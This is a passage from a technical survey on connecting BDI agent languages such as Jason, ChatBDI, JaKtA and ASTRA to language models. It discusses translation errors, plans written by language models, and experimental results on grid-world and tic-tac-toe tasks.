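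Errors in the speech act can be worse, because they change the kind of mental state a sentence produces. Gatti and colleagues report that most classification errors involved questions phrased as statements, or commands such as "tell me", where the verb suggests `tell` but the speaker is asking. If Giacomo types "there's a bid for the Paris flight?" and the model classifies it as `tell`, the agent adds the belief he was asking about. If he asks `maria` to place a bid and the model classifies that as `tell`, the agent gains a belief about a bid but doesn't place one. ChatBDI also allows messages to all the agents at once, so a single error could put the same false belief into every agent's belief base.

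The source tag adds to the confusion, because a program may use it to trust some senders more than others. ChatBDInt delivers its translations under the user's name, so the tag attributes to Giacomo a claim he never made. His original words are still in the chat, but the tag doesn't show that a model translated them.

### Which errors a user can correct

A point in the design's favor is that the user can notice errors and rephrase. ChatBDI supports this with two safeguards, the threshold in the second step of the pipeline and a plan that ChatBDInt gives every agent in advance for messages the agent cannot process. Both produce a "not understood" message, and the agent does not act on the failed translation.

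These safeguards catch sentences unrelated to anything in the agent's vocabulary and messages the agent cannot handle, such as a goal with no plan. They miss every error that produces a usable message. The threshold tests only whether a sentence resembles some literal, and "from Athens to Paris" resembles a bid as much as "from Paris to Athens" does. Lowering the permitted distance would reject more matches, both good and bad, and would still not detect swapped cities.

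A developer can look for errors that get through by opening Jason's debugging window and comparing the bid in the belief base with the chat. This is an advantage over a chatbot, which has no list of beliefs to inspect. It helps users less, since people who talk to agents through ChatBDI may not read AgentSpeak. They can ask `maria` what bids it has, but the question goes through the same translator, and the reply has to be translated too.

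Correcting the error is also harder than finding it. Jason has an `untell` message for withdrawing a belief, but the full paper does not list it among the performatives considered. If Giacomo repeats his bid more clearly, Jason adds the right belief but keeps the wrong one unless the programmer has written a plan to remove it. In an auction, the agent may have acted on the wrong belief before anyone checks.

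Gatti and colleagues concede that translations may be wrong in either direction and call for fail-safe mechanisms. For high-security settings, they suggest older chatbot frameworks such as Rasa and Dialogflow, which sort each sentence into one of a fixed set of intents. An earlier project, Dial4JaCa, connected Jason agents to Dialogflow, for instance to allocate hospital beds. Dial4JaCa needs training examples for every new domain, but Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that it is more reliable within that domain.

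### When the model explains a plan

In the other direction, the language model turns the agents' messages into English. This is easier because an agent's message already includes its performative, and its symbols are often English words. Gatti and colleagues use the same method to explain plans. In a demonstration with a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, a user asks how the owner gets a beer. ChatBDInt sends the robot an `askHow` message, the robot returns a plan from its library, and the language model receives the plan with an instruction to describe it.

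The plan that comes back is exactly the one Jason would use. The description may not be. Take this plan from the vacuum robot:

`+!clean : dirty <- suck; !move; !clean.`

The robot's plan has no stopping point, so the robot circles the floor forever, vacuuming wherever it finds dirt. A language model explaining the plan might well write, plausibly but wrongly, that the robot stops once the whole floor is clean. A person who relied on that explanation might report a fault when the robot kept going. The tests measured only the translation from English into KQML, so there is no figure for how often explanations differ from the plans they describe. According to the paper's comparison of conversational systems, the agent's intent "may be distorted" when a BDI agent is combined with a language model.

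`askHow` retrieves a plan from the library, so even an accurate description of that plan shows only how the agent handles an event in general. If the robot has three plans for the same event, ChatBDI describes all three, and the user still has to find out which of them ran. Explaining a particular action requires a record of the run. Yan, Burattini and colleagues built a prototype that derives explanations from the logs of agents in JaCaMo, the platform that combines Jason with tools for building the agents' environment.

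ChatBDI's explanations don't affect what the agent does. A bad explanation misleads the reader but doesn't change the agent's beliefs, goals or plans, so anyone who can read AgentSpeak can check it against the plan.

The injected plans complicate that check a little. ChatBDInt adds them while the program is running, so an agent's source file no longer shows its whole plan library. The additions are harmless in themselves, but they show that another agent can insert plans, and Gatti and colleagues warn of security risks in sensitive settings.

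### A robot with one command

Frering, Steinbauer-Wagner and Holzinger (2025) built the system closest to ChatBDI. They connected a robot's Jason program to GPT-4o, a much larger model than those in the ChatBDI tests. According to *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025), the model turns spoken-style requests into a form the BDI agent can process and phrases explanations of the robot's behavior based on the agent's current state.

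Gatti and colleagues report that the robot's translator handles a single command, `goto(X, Y)`, with a prompt written for that one application. This makes it far less general than ChatBDI, which takes its vocabulary from whatever agents it finds, but it also removes most opportunities for error. The model only has to fill in the two arguments, without finding the right literal or distinguishing a statement from a question. If it gets an argument wrong, however, the result is again a well-formed goal, and the robot will reason correctly from it and drive to the wrong place.

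Al Owayyed and colleagues narrow the model's task in another way. Their BDI agent plays a bullied child in a chat, so that volunteers can practice for a children's helpline. The model matches each message from the volunteer against a fixed list of intents, which is easier than composing a new statement with six arguments. The program then adjusts the child's beliefs, such as how far the volunteer can be trusted. In a small test with 12 messages expressing 14 intents, the model found all 14, the median human coder found 13 and an older classifier found 12.

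When no intent matches, a component of their agent called the bypass prompts the language model to answer in the child's voice, and the reply goes straight to the volunteer. This is much more natural in conversation than ChatBDI's "not understood", and 26 of 37 participants preferred the version with the language model to the one without. But the BDI program does not choose the reply, and the volunteer's message leaves the child's beliefs unchanged. ChatBDI's refusal is clumsier, but a plan in the agent's library accounts for everything it does.

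*Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the classical program. It presents a conceptual framework, with no running system or experiments, that adds a purpose, behavioral guidelines and a fuller account of actions to beliefs, desires and intentions. The main example is a medical assistant that believes a patient's test results are serious. One of its guidelines is to deliver sensitive news only when a human is involved, so it books an appointment with the doctor and doesn't reveal the diagnosis.

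The framework is broad enough to fit almost any chatbot. Beliefs may be entries in a database or spread through a language model's parameters, and Walker and colleagues consider a fixed plan library neither necessary nor desirable for systems built on such models. This breadth is reasonable for comparing designs, but for grounding it loses what makes `maria`'s beliefs useful, which is that a person can find one, change it and predict the effect. Walker and colleagues note that changing a system's desires and guidelines requires retraining when they are implicit in its parameters. They also call experiments a necessary next step.

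### Where the intentions come from

Gatti and colleagues argue that a language model produces fluent sentences but is not a speaker, because it has no goals or intentions behind them. BDI agents have goals and intentions but no natural language, so ChatBDI gives the model an "intentional brain" and the agent a "language actuator" (an actuator is a part, such as a motor, that carries out a machine's commands). They expect future AI agents to be neurosymbolic systems like this, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and cite *Agency and generation: Friends or enemies?*, a 2025 conference paper that two of them wrote with Daniela Briola and Rem Collier.

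The argument is convincing for what the agents say to people. The auctioneer announces a winner because a step in one of its plans sends that message, and the plan is running because the auction has ended. A developer can trace the announcement back through the intention to the event that caused it. A language model on its own has no comparable record, and any reasons it gives for a sentence are only more generated text.

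The intention belongs to the Jason program, though, not to the model. If a programmer replaced the model with another, or with fixed templates, the auctioneer would announce the same winner for the same reason. The intention covers only the KQML message. The model chooses the English words, and any difference in meaning between them and the message is unintended.

The argument is less useful for what people say to the agents, because the relevant intention is Giacomo's and the BDI program can access it only through the translation. `maria` can't determine from the program's explicit goals whether he was asking or telling.

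*Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026) describes ChatBDI as part of VEsNA, a larger project that gives Jason agents bodies in three-dimensional game worlds. Here too, ChatBDI matches a user's sentence to the agent's beliefs and plans, and a language model fills in the template. The agent chooses among plans using a separate component, its temper, which consists of a fixed personality and a changeable mood. Programmers annotate each plan with a temper, and the agent either picks the plan whose temper is closest to its own or makes a weighted random draw. A person can reconstruct the closest-match choice from the recorded values, but after a random draw can recover only how likely each plan was.

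Gatti and colleagues also want to extend the translation to `tellHow`, so that a user could teach an agent a new plan by describing it in English. A mistranslation would then go into the plan library, and the agent would repeat the error every time it ran the plan.

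## JaKtA: plans written by a language model at run time

JaKtA is an AgentSpeak-style BDI language embedded in the general-purpose language Kotlin. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends it so that an agent without a plan for a goal can have a language model write one and add it to the plan library. In NatBDI and ChatBDI, people write the plans, and the model only judges a condition or translates a message.

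BDI researchers have long wanted agents that can make their own plans. A classical planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a desired one, so it needs to know the preconditions and effects of every action. BDI programs rarely contain this information. An action like `move` calls the code that drives the motors, and a goal like `!reach(home)` is often just a name that triggers some plan. Léveillé's tool works without this information by starting from a logical formula that defines the goal. Ciatto and colleagues instead rely on the names of goals and actions. Programmers tend to choose names that resemble ordinary English, so a language model can use them to guess what a goal or an action is for.

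The design follows a proposal by Ricci, Mariani and colleagues in *The Cognitive Hourglass* (2024), and two of them later worked on the JaKtA extension. The proposal was for "generative BDI architectures", which keep the BDI reasoning cycle and use generative models at key steps. The hourglass in the title is a picture of layered software, in which the Internet Protocol is the narrow neck of the internet. Many applications run above it and many kinds of network below it, and all depend on the same small set of rules. Ricci and colleagues want goals, plans, beliefs, constraints and explanations to form a similar neck between people and whatever technology runs an agent.

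They argue against "eliminativism", the attitude that such concepts are unnecessary once a language model behaves like an agent without them. They point out that chemists kept the laws of bonding after physics explained them. People design and check software in terms of goals and plans, and a system that gives them only prompts is hard to build from parts or to understand. The paper leaves open how the neck would work in practice. JaKtA is one concrete attempt, because the model has to return its answer as a BDI plan.

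### When the agent requests a plan

The plan-generation procedure takes a goal and returns one or more plans, at least one of which must handle that goal. Ciatto and colleagues set four constraints:

- No two of the plans may have both the same trigger and the same context.
- The plans should use goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, where these help.
- They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
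- They may not use an action that the agent does not have.

The last two constraints differ because a BDI agent can get a plan later for a subgoal the model makes up, but it has no code to execute for a made-up action such as `teleport(home)`.

A programmer can request plans on demand by putting the action `generate_plan` in the body of a hand-written plan. Anyone reading the plan library can then see which goals depend on the model. In the reactive version, the interpreter starts plan generation itself when it has no plan for an event, so the programmer does not have to predict which plans will be missing. If generation fails, the goal fails, as it would in an ordinary BDI agent.

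Battistini (2025), in a master's thesis also titled *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, describes the software in more detail. The thesis proposes a third option, a background intention that looks for missing plans before the agent needs them, though another intention might need a plan before it has been generated. The thesis also shows that the reactive prototype calls the model only if no plan has the right trigger. If there are such plans but none of their contexts holds, the prototype logs the reason and doesn't request another plan. So if the model overlooks a case when it writes a set of plans, the agent will not request a plan for that case later.

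In Battistini's tests, the model took 1.5 seconds on average to reply, and 6.1 seconds at most. An agent that stopped its whole reasoning cycle while it waited could not react to anything, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan. A vacuum robot waiting for a plan to deal with a broken pot could then keep cleaning the other rooms, and could still stop if somebody stepped in front of it.

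Because of the wait, the model also works from an old description of the world. A plan that tells the robot to go north because north was free may be out of date when it arrives. A plan with the condition `free(D)` is safer, because the interpreter checks the condition against the agent's current beliefs when it selects the plan.

### From the agent's state to a stored plan

The procedure turns the agent's state into a prompt. The part specific to each request contains the goal and its meaning, the agent's current beliefs and goals, and all the beliefs, goals and actions it could have. This last group matters because a good plan may have to deal with obstacles even if the robot can't see any at the moment. The rest of the prompt is the same for every request. It explains what a BDI agent is and how AgentSpeak plans work, states the constraints, gives general advice such as breaking a task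 into smaller ones, and instructs the model to answer as if it were the agent.

The reply has to be in a format that an ordinary parser can read. Ciatto and colleagues suggest one based on YAML, a common format for configuration files, because models have seen far more YAML than AgentSpeak. A plan for stepping onto an object in a neighboring cell looks like this:

```
EVENT: achieve reach(X)
CONDITIONS:
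  - there_is(X, D)
OPERATIONS:
  - execute move(D)
```

The three headings correspond to the trigger, context and body of an AgentSpeak plan. The words `achieve` and `execute` distinguish goals from actions. After the parser converts the reply, the plans go into the library, and the interpreter selects among them by its usual rules.

The exchange is short. Battistini's full prompt has 1,041 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the replies averaged 223 tokens. The 360 runs in the thesis cost about one dollar in total, although one of the four models was free.

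### A robot that has to find home

The paper's running example is a robot on a grid. It can move to any of the eight neighboring cells and perceives only those cells and its own. Its beliefs record which directions are free, which contain obstacles and where it can see objects. It has the goal `!reach(home)`, but it cannot see home and has no plans.

The interpreter finds nothing that handles the goal and calls the model. According to Ciatto and colleagues, a good reply would contain three plans, shown here with shorter variable names:

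```
+!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).

+!reach(X) : there_is(X, D) <- move(D).

+!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _) <-
    ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

The first plan has an empty body because it applies when the robot is already at the object. The second moves the robot onto a nearby object that it can see. The third applies when the object is out of sight, and it picks a free direction, takes a step and posts the goal again. Because `X` is a variable, the same plans will also work if the robot later has to reach a box.

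The contexts of the first two plans are different, as the constraint requires, but they overlap. When the robot is at home, `there_is(home, here)` also matches `there_is(X, D)`, with `here` as the direction. The order of the plans then determines which one runs. In this case the order makes little difference, since moving `here` means staying put, but the constraint would also allow two overlapping plans with conflicting bodies.

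The third plan contains `?random_free_dir(D)`. The question mark indicates a test goal, a request for information. Neither the programmer nor the agent has used this name before. The model has invented it, and the robot has no plan for it. When the robot gets to that step, it calls the model again, which might supply:

```
+?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & D \== here.
```

This plan also has an empty body. Its context requires a free direction other than `here` and assigns that direction to `D`, so the robot can now take its first step. In this way the agent could build a hierarchy of plans, with each request covering only the next level down.

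The answer is flawed, however, because nothing in the plan is random. An interpreter that takes the first matching belief, as Jason does by default, will choose the same direction whenever the same cells are free. Suppose it tries north first, then northwest, northeast, west and east, the order in which the paper lists the free cells in its example. On an otherwise empty grid, the robot walks north to the edge and then west to the corner. From there it steps east, then steps back because west is free again. Unless home comes into view on the way, the robot will alternate between those two cells forever.

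Every action in the plan works, and every belief it uses is true. Its only fault is that it does not choose randomly, although the goal's name includes the word "random". A programmer who read only the third `reach` plan would expect the robot to wander all over the grid.

### Names that the model reads

Jason treats names as arbitrary symbols, as the change from `dirty` to `g0034` showed. In JaKtA, renaming a belief still has no effect on the plans already in the library, if the programmer changes every occurrence. But it can affect the next plan the language model writes, because the name is part of the model's input.

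Suppose a programmer renames `obstacle` to `marker` throughout the robot's program and sensor code. The prompt now lists `marker(south)` among the robot's beliefs. A model could easily take a marker for a signpost and write this plan:

```
+!reach(X) : marker(D) <- move(D); !reach(X).
```

The robot would then try to walk into the wall to the south. In Battistini's grid world, a move into an obstacle has no effect, so the robot would post the goal again and try again.

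Ciatto and colleagues therefore let JaKtA programmers explain the name of a belief, goal or action in English, in a `.meaning` block after it. Programmers can also describe beliefs and goals that the agent doesn't have yet, in blocks marked `admissible`. The descriptions work as templates, so from one description of `obstacle(Direction)`, the software can produce "there is an obstacle to the south" for the belief `obstacle(south)`. If the programmer kept that description after changing the name to `marker`, the model would be much less likely to send the robot into the wall.

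Programmers have to write these descriptions themselves, because a program that generated them could get the intended meaning wrong. Their job changes from writing a plan for every situation to writing a few basic plans and explaining the vocabulary.

Battistini measured how much the explanations help, using a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and home in a corner. One version of the prompt left out all the descriptions. Another included them, and a third added remarks, which are further instructions about the environment and the use of actions. The names stayed the same throughout. Each figure is the share of about 30 runs in which the robot reached home:

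| Model | Names only | With meanings | With meanings and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Names such as `reach`, `obstacle` and `there_is` are already good English, but they were almost useless without descriptions. This may be partly because the descriptions also supply facts. For example, only the description of the robot's `getDirectionToMove` action includes the fact that the direction it returns is free of obstacles. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of wording, and neither Battistini nor Ciatto and colleagues tested the effect of changing only a name.

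A meaning annotation is also only text, which the interpreter never uses. If a programmer changes the sensor code and forgets to update the annotation, the old plans keep working and the model receives false information. *The Gap Between BDI Agents and Semantic Hypermedia* (Burattini, Baiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter way to define terms. On the Semantic Web, a set of standards for machine-readable data, publishers define their vocabulary in ontologies, whose axioms state how the terms relate. A reasoning program applies those axioms mechanically, whatever the terms are called. BDI beliefs usually have no shared definitions. A developer who imports the statement that Alice is a person can write it as `type(alice, person)` or `triple(alice, type, person)`, and has to choose one and use it consistently.

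The words in a JaKtA program affect behavior, unlike the labels that McDermott criticized. They do so through what the model has learned about English, which may not match what a particular robot's sensors and motors do.

### Twenty runs with four models

Ciatto and colleagues tested the reactive version on the task of reaching home. The robot started with no plans, but its program included the natural-language descriptions. Each of four models had five attempts. They also counted the goals and beliefs that each model invented, and the times it used a known goal or belief in a way that did not fit its description, which they call semantic misalignment. The counts are averages per run:

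| Model | Reached home | 95% interval | Invented goals | Invented beliefs | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 57–100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 (thinking) | 60% | 23–88% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 12–77% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 4–62% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, give the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with so few runs. When all n runs succeed, the lower end is

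n / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

For five out of five this is 5 / 8.84, or about 57%. A model that fails two times in five could therefore match GPT-4.1's perfect score without extraordinary luck. Even the intervals for the best and worst models overlap slightly. If those two models were equally good, one of them would still get five of the six successes in their ten runs about 5% of the time. The results give little basis for ranking the models in between.

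The columns on invention and misuse are more interesting than the ranking, because reaching home does not prove that the words in a plan have kept their meanings. GPT-4.1 always got the robot home, but it also misused a known goal about once per run. Gemini succeeded only once, though it misused nothing.

This matters once other plans depend on the same words. Suppose the model uses `reach(X)` to mean "take one step toward X" and adds another goal that repeats it until the robot arrives, so the robot gets home. Later, a programmer writes a plan that posts `!reach(box)` and then picks up the box, relying on the documented meaning of `reach`. The robot takes one step and tries to pick up a box that is still three cells away.

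The misuse counts also need some caution. Battistini explains in the thesis that high counts for beliefs often came from models introducing beliefs they then did not use. This makes the plans harder to read, but it is less serious than giving an existing word a new meaning.

A human solution to the task needs three plans and no new goals or beliefs. GPT-4.1 wrote two plans, while the other models wrote between 3.8 and 5 on average. Both of GPT-4.1's plans used variables, so they could apply to other objects. Gemini's plans were also all general, but they did not help the robot get home. Only one in five of DeepSeek's plans used variables.

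The four models date from around early 2025 and are far behind those available now, so their success rates give little evidence of how a current model would do on such a small grid. The question about meanings depends less on the models' age, because a better model would still have to infer what a programmer had in mind from a name and a sentence.

### A larger test by the same group

The 360 runs in Battistini's thesis are the closest thing to a replication, although they come from the same research group. Both experiments use GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but the thesis uses newer or smaller versions of Claude and Gemini. Battistini ran each model ten times with each combination of the three prompts and three temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.

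With the full prompt and the lowest temperature, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek succeeded in all ten runs, giving a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 72%. At the middle temperature, DeepSeek still succeeded every time, while GPT-4.1's success rate dropped to 70%. In the paper, DeepSeek had succeeded in only two of five runs, so its low ranking there may have been due to chance or to the settings.

The test does not support building plans through repeated requests, as in the `random_free_dir` example. The model received more than one request in only eight runs, including one with nine requests, and the robot did not get home in any of them. Usually the model wrote plans for its invented goals in the same reply, so the agent did not need to send another request. The task also gave the model little reason to postpone anything, because `getDirectionToMove` already did what the invented subgoal was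 meant to do.

Some successful runs were very inefficient. With plans written by a person, the agent reached home in 33 steps. Successful runs averaged 38 steps with DeepSeek's plans and 1,033 with GPT-4.1's. A household robot that took 30 times as long as necessary would hardly count as successful. Battistini suggests that general plans sometimes sacrifice efficiency, which would fit DeepSeek's habit of writing plans only for `home`.

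In both studies, a language model also scored the generated plans by comparing them with the human ones. In the paper, GPT-4.1 received the highest score, 0.60 out of 1, and Ciatto and colleagues took this as a sign that its plans were reusable. In the thesis, Gemini 2.5 Flash received the highest score but had the lowest success rate. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores are poor evidence of whether a plan works, and they may partly reflect a model's preference for its own style.

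### What a stored plan guarantees

JaKtA has an advantage over systems that call a model for every decision, because it doesn't need the model to run a plan that is already in the library. The interpreter checks the plan's context by exact matching, whereas NatBDI needs its classifier for every test. A programmer can read, correct or delete a JaKtA plan before its next use, and the software logs the messages to and from the model. If the robot turns west, a person can find the plan responsible and the model's reply that it came from, but not why the model wrote it that way.

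The context is only as reliable as the model that wrote it, however, and nobody has to approve a plan before the agent runs it. In one of DeepSeek's replies in the thesis, the plan for when the robot has reached home executes `stop()`, which the prompt describes as stopping the agent. This does no harm in the experiment because the robot has nothing else to do, but a robot that was also supposed to vacuum would shut down on arrival and leave the floor dirty. That run would still count as a success, because Battistini only required the robot to enter the right cell.

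In the same reply, the model introduces a belief called `visited(Location)` and explains that it marks places where the agent has already been. None of the plans adds this belief or tests for it, so the robot has no memory of its route. The prompt had told the model to use everything it invented.

JaKtA adds the model's explanations of new terms to the agent's vocabulary, alongside those the programmer wrote. A later request could therefore present `visited` to the model as an established belief. A plan that used this belief to avoid revisiting cells would treat every cell as new.

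The prototype tracks each step of a generated plan and deletes the plan if a step fails. Battistini states that a plan can pass this test without achieving its goal, because no mechanism checks whether the goal was achieved. The plan that moves the robot back and forth between two cells would pass, because each move succeeds. The plan that keeps trying to move the robot into a wall would also pass if the environment does not report the blocked move as a failure.

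For this task, a better check would be easy to add. The thesis describes `reach(Object)` as the goal of having the object at the agent's position, and gives the corresponding belief, `there_is(Object, here)`. An interpreter could test for that belief when the plan ends. At present, only the model receives this condition, as part of an English sentence. As in Jason, `!reach(box)` counts as achieved once its plan has run, even if somebody has taken the box away. Many goals have no such simple test, though, and Ciatto and colleagues leave verification at run time to future work.

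Plan generation also affects the rest of the agent. Agents that use it currently ignore the source tags on beliefs, because including them would have complicated the prompt. A generated plan therefore can't distinguish an obstacle the robot has seen from one that another agent has reported. New plans also replace existing ones with the same trigger and context. Since the model's reply may contain plans for several goals, it could apparently overwrite a plan that a person had written and tested.

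Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, give the model still more freedom. Their BDI agent starts with a description of its environment and a few basic programming functions, but no task-specific goals. When it perceives something that it cannot interpret or use, a language model proposes new goals and writes the code for new actions, which Ciatto and colleagues forbid. The agent then tries out the new behavior and keeps it only if it works. In early experiments, the agent found goals and working behaviors on its own, but it had trouble carrying them over to later situations and became less reliable as the environment grew more complex.

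## ASTRA and the Utah agent: decisions made by model calls inside the agent loop

A JaKtA agent can run a plan in its library without the language model that wrote it. Two other hybrids call a model again at each decision. In ASTRA, a language related to AgentSpeak, programmers write the plans and query the model at particular steps. In an agent from the University of Utah, model calls carry out most of the reasoning cycle, including forming beliefs and selecting plans.

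### Prompts filled from the belief base

*astra-langchain4j* describes a library by Rem Collier, Katharine Beaumont and Andrei Ciortea that connects ASTRA to models from OpenAI and Google. A step in a plan can use the library to send a prompt and store the reply in a variable. The programmer writes the prompt as a template with gaps, such as a riddle about why the `${animal}` crossed the road, and the program fills the gaps before sending it. A second template describes the form of the reply. If the prompt specifies the format `**Result <answer>**`, the library extracts the text in place of `<answer>`, and the plan can then test whether it is YES or NO.

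Beliefs can also fill the gaps in a prompt. In a small example, the agent believes `food("nuts")`, `food("apples")` and `food("oranges")`, and the program asks the model which are fruits. The library looks up the beliefs when it sends the prompt, so the list is always current. Programmers choose which kinds of belief to include. A belief they leave out can't affect the model's reply, though it can still affect which plan runs.

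How much this leaves to the model depends on the plan. One of the sample programs, a travel planner, has four agents that each prompt a model for one part of an itinerary, such as local activities or language tips. The main agent stores their order as a belief and contacts them in that order, regardless of what the models write. A programmer can change the order by editing the belief.

### A tic-tac-toe player that asks for its moves

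In the tic-tac-toe program, the model makes the decision that matters most. The agent's beliefs include the current board and which symbol it plays. Hand-written plans deal with the game server and the taking of turns. When the agent has to move, it posts the test goal `?location(row, column)`, and a plan like this one answers it (`fill` and `extract` stand for several lines each):

```
rule +?location(int row, int column) :
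    token(string t) & board(JsonNode b) {
  prompt = fill(b, t);
  model.chat(prompt, string reply);
  [row, column] = extract(reply);
}
```

The rest of the agent does not depend on how the plan finds a cell, so Collier and colleagues could write several players that differ only here. Their baseline uses no language model and takes the first free cell, reading the board row by row. The others played against it:

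| Player | How it chooses a cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | asks for the best move | lost consistently, and sometimes chose an occupied cell |
| Reflective | asks for a move, then asks whether the move is good | no better |
| Defensive | asks whether it can lose, then asks for a move to suit the answer | won consistently for a while, then lost again the next day |

The baseline is a very weak opponent. Suppose it plays X and moves first, and the model's agent takes the center. After the baseline's second move, the board looks like this:

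```
X | X | .
. | O | .
. | . | .
```

The agent has to block in the top right corner, which also gives it two symbols on a diagonal. The baseline then takes the first free cell, on the left of the middle row, and the agent, having needed only one block, wins by taking the bottom left corner.

Having the model review moves did not help because its reviews were unreliable too. It sometimes rejected a block that would have stopped the opponent from winning. After each rejection, the program asked for a different move, and in some games the model rejected every available move, including at least one good one. The defensive player's first question, "Can I lose the game?", had a different problem, since the literal answer is yes on most unfinished boards.

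This evidence is anecdotal. Collier and colleagues do not report how many games were played, so the defensive player's success may have been luck. The models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were small models from 2024. Newer models were not necessarily better at such games. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models with strong results in advanced mathematics often struggled with simple variants of tic-tac-toe. Those models are also dated now, so neither study is much of a guide to how a current model would play.

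The prompt may also be partly to blame, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge. In their published outline, it requests the move as `<X>, <Y>`, and the program reads the first number as the row. But X normally gives the horizontal position, which would be the column. Unless the description of the board made clear which number was the row, a model could choose the right cell and have the program play a different one.

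### A check on the cell and a check on the move

Occupied cells are easy to catch. Suppose the agent has a belief such as `free(0, 2)` for every empty cell, counting rows and columns from 0. In AgentSpeak notation, the programmer would add one line after the step that extracts the answer:

```
?free(Row, Column);
```

If the belief base contains no such cell, the test fails and so does the plan. A second plan could then call the model again or take the first free cell. The test also rejects a cell off the board, such as one in row 3.

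On the board above, however, the bottom right corner is free. If the model chooses it, the move passes the check and the baseline wins on its next turn. Swapped coordinates can also lose the game. If the model chooses the top right corner to block the baseline but writes the horizontal position first, it will answer `2, 0`. The program reads this as row 2, column 0, the bottom left corner. That cell is also free, so the move passes the check and the baseline wins.

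A programmer could catch both mistakes by adding a rule that looks for lines with two of the opponent's symbols and an empty cell, but a program that can find the necessary block doesn't need a model to choose it. Similarly, a program that could fully check the quality of tic-tac-toe moves could play the game without a model. In less well-defined tasks, programmers use a model because they can't write such rules, so they can usually check only whether an answer is permissible.

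A log of the game would record that the goal `?location` was active, along with the board, the program's prompt and the model's reply, but not why the model chose one corner over another. Some of the explanation may lie inside the network, since *Goal Encoding in LLMs* reports an internal encoding of the next subgoal that affects the next action. An ASTRA program receives only text from the model, so its log cannot record any such encoding.

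### Building a different tower

Collier and colleagues also tried the model on Towerworld, a simulated table where a gripper stacks blocks. The library turned the agent's beliefs into sentences about which block was on which, and the prompt added the two possible actions, `pickup` and `putdown`. When the program requested one action at a time, the model sometimes picked the right first block but struggled with the second move. It did better when the program requested the whole sequence, and it built a tower of blocks a, b and c.

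Collier and colleagues then added block d and changed the goal to a tower of b, a and d. The new goal was in the prompt, but the model returned a plan much like the one for a, b and c. In this case, the agent's goal had little control over the actions the model proposed. This is only one failure, though, and they didn't pursue harder arrangements.

The interpreter still controls how the agent carries out the plan. After each `pickup`, the program waits until the agent believes that the gripper is holding the block before it starts the next step in the model's sequence. The agent may still build the wrong tower if the sequence itself is wrong, even when it executes every step correctly.

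### A reasoning cycle made of model calls

Lawton and colleagues at Utah argue that language models are unreliable over long tasks because they contradict themselves and drop commitments. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 30 steps without error only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). They therefore store beliefs, goals and plans outside the model, which reads and updates them in separate stages.

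Their running example is a question from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, calculations and reading files. It asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run from the Earth to the Moon at its closest, at his record pace. The expected answer is 17. The agent stores six things:

| Stored item | Contents |
|---|---|
| `schemaBeliefs` | abstract features of the task, such as "task requires computing a ratio" |
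| `groundBeliefs` | named values, such as `denominator` with the value 20.9 km/h |
| `desires` | goals in ordinary English |
| `currentIntention` | the goal the agent is pursuing, with a condition for having met it |
| `planLibrary` | plans, with counts of their uses, successes and failures |
| `intentionHistory` | records of earlier attempts |

Lawton and colleagues divide the cycle into seven phases.

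1. Perceive: the model reads the question and writes both kinds of belief and a desire.
2. Formalize: the model turns the desire into an intention with a type, here `compute_ratio_retrieval_rounding`, and a condition for success.
3. Deliberate: the program sends the model the intention, the beliefs and the entire plan library in one prompt and asks for a plan that matches. If none does, another call writes one.
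4. Execute: the model works through the steps with a web search, a command line and a file reader. Steps that don't depend on each other, such as finding the pace and finding the distance, run at the same time.
5. Verify: the program tests whether each step had the required result. If not, the agent returns to phase 3 with the beliefs it has gathered so far.
6. Satisfy: the program tests the intention's own condition and either finishes or starts another cycle, up to a limit.
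7. Review: after every three intentions, the model goes through the plan library and keeps, revises or deletes each plan.

The model therefore has far more influence over plan selection here than in NatBDI, where a classifier compares individual pairs of sentences and a fixed rule combines the results. The Utah prompt includes instructions to compare types, conditions and parameters, but the model does this in a single reply, so a wrong match leaves no record of which condition the model misjudged.

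The model writes one desire for each question, and this desire becomes the current intention, so the agent does not choose between competing intentions. Future work includes a filter, trained by reinforcement learning, for choosing among intentions.

### What "self-aware" means at Utah

The agent is "self-aware" only in that its prompts describe how the rest of the program will use the model's output. The phase 1 prompt, for instance, states that the abstract beliefs will be used to find plans, so they should not mention Kipchoge or the Moon. The phase 2 prompt describes the available tests and recommends a condition that the program can check without another model call, such as `ground_belief(final_answer) is known`.

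Explaining the format this way seems to help. About 90% of the conditions on plan steps are in the simple form that the program can check by matching text. For the rest, it uses a logic program or another model call. Lawton and colleagues have proposed but not yet run a comparison with prompts that lack the explanations.

However, the simple check `ground_belief(denominator) is known` only tests whether a belief called `denominator` exists, whatever its value. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and arrived at an answer of about 0.00036. The speed of light, stored as `denominator`, passes the check just as a running speed does. The intention's own condition is no stricter, since any value called `final_answer` satisfies it.

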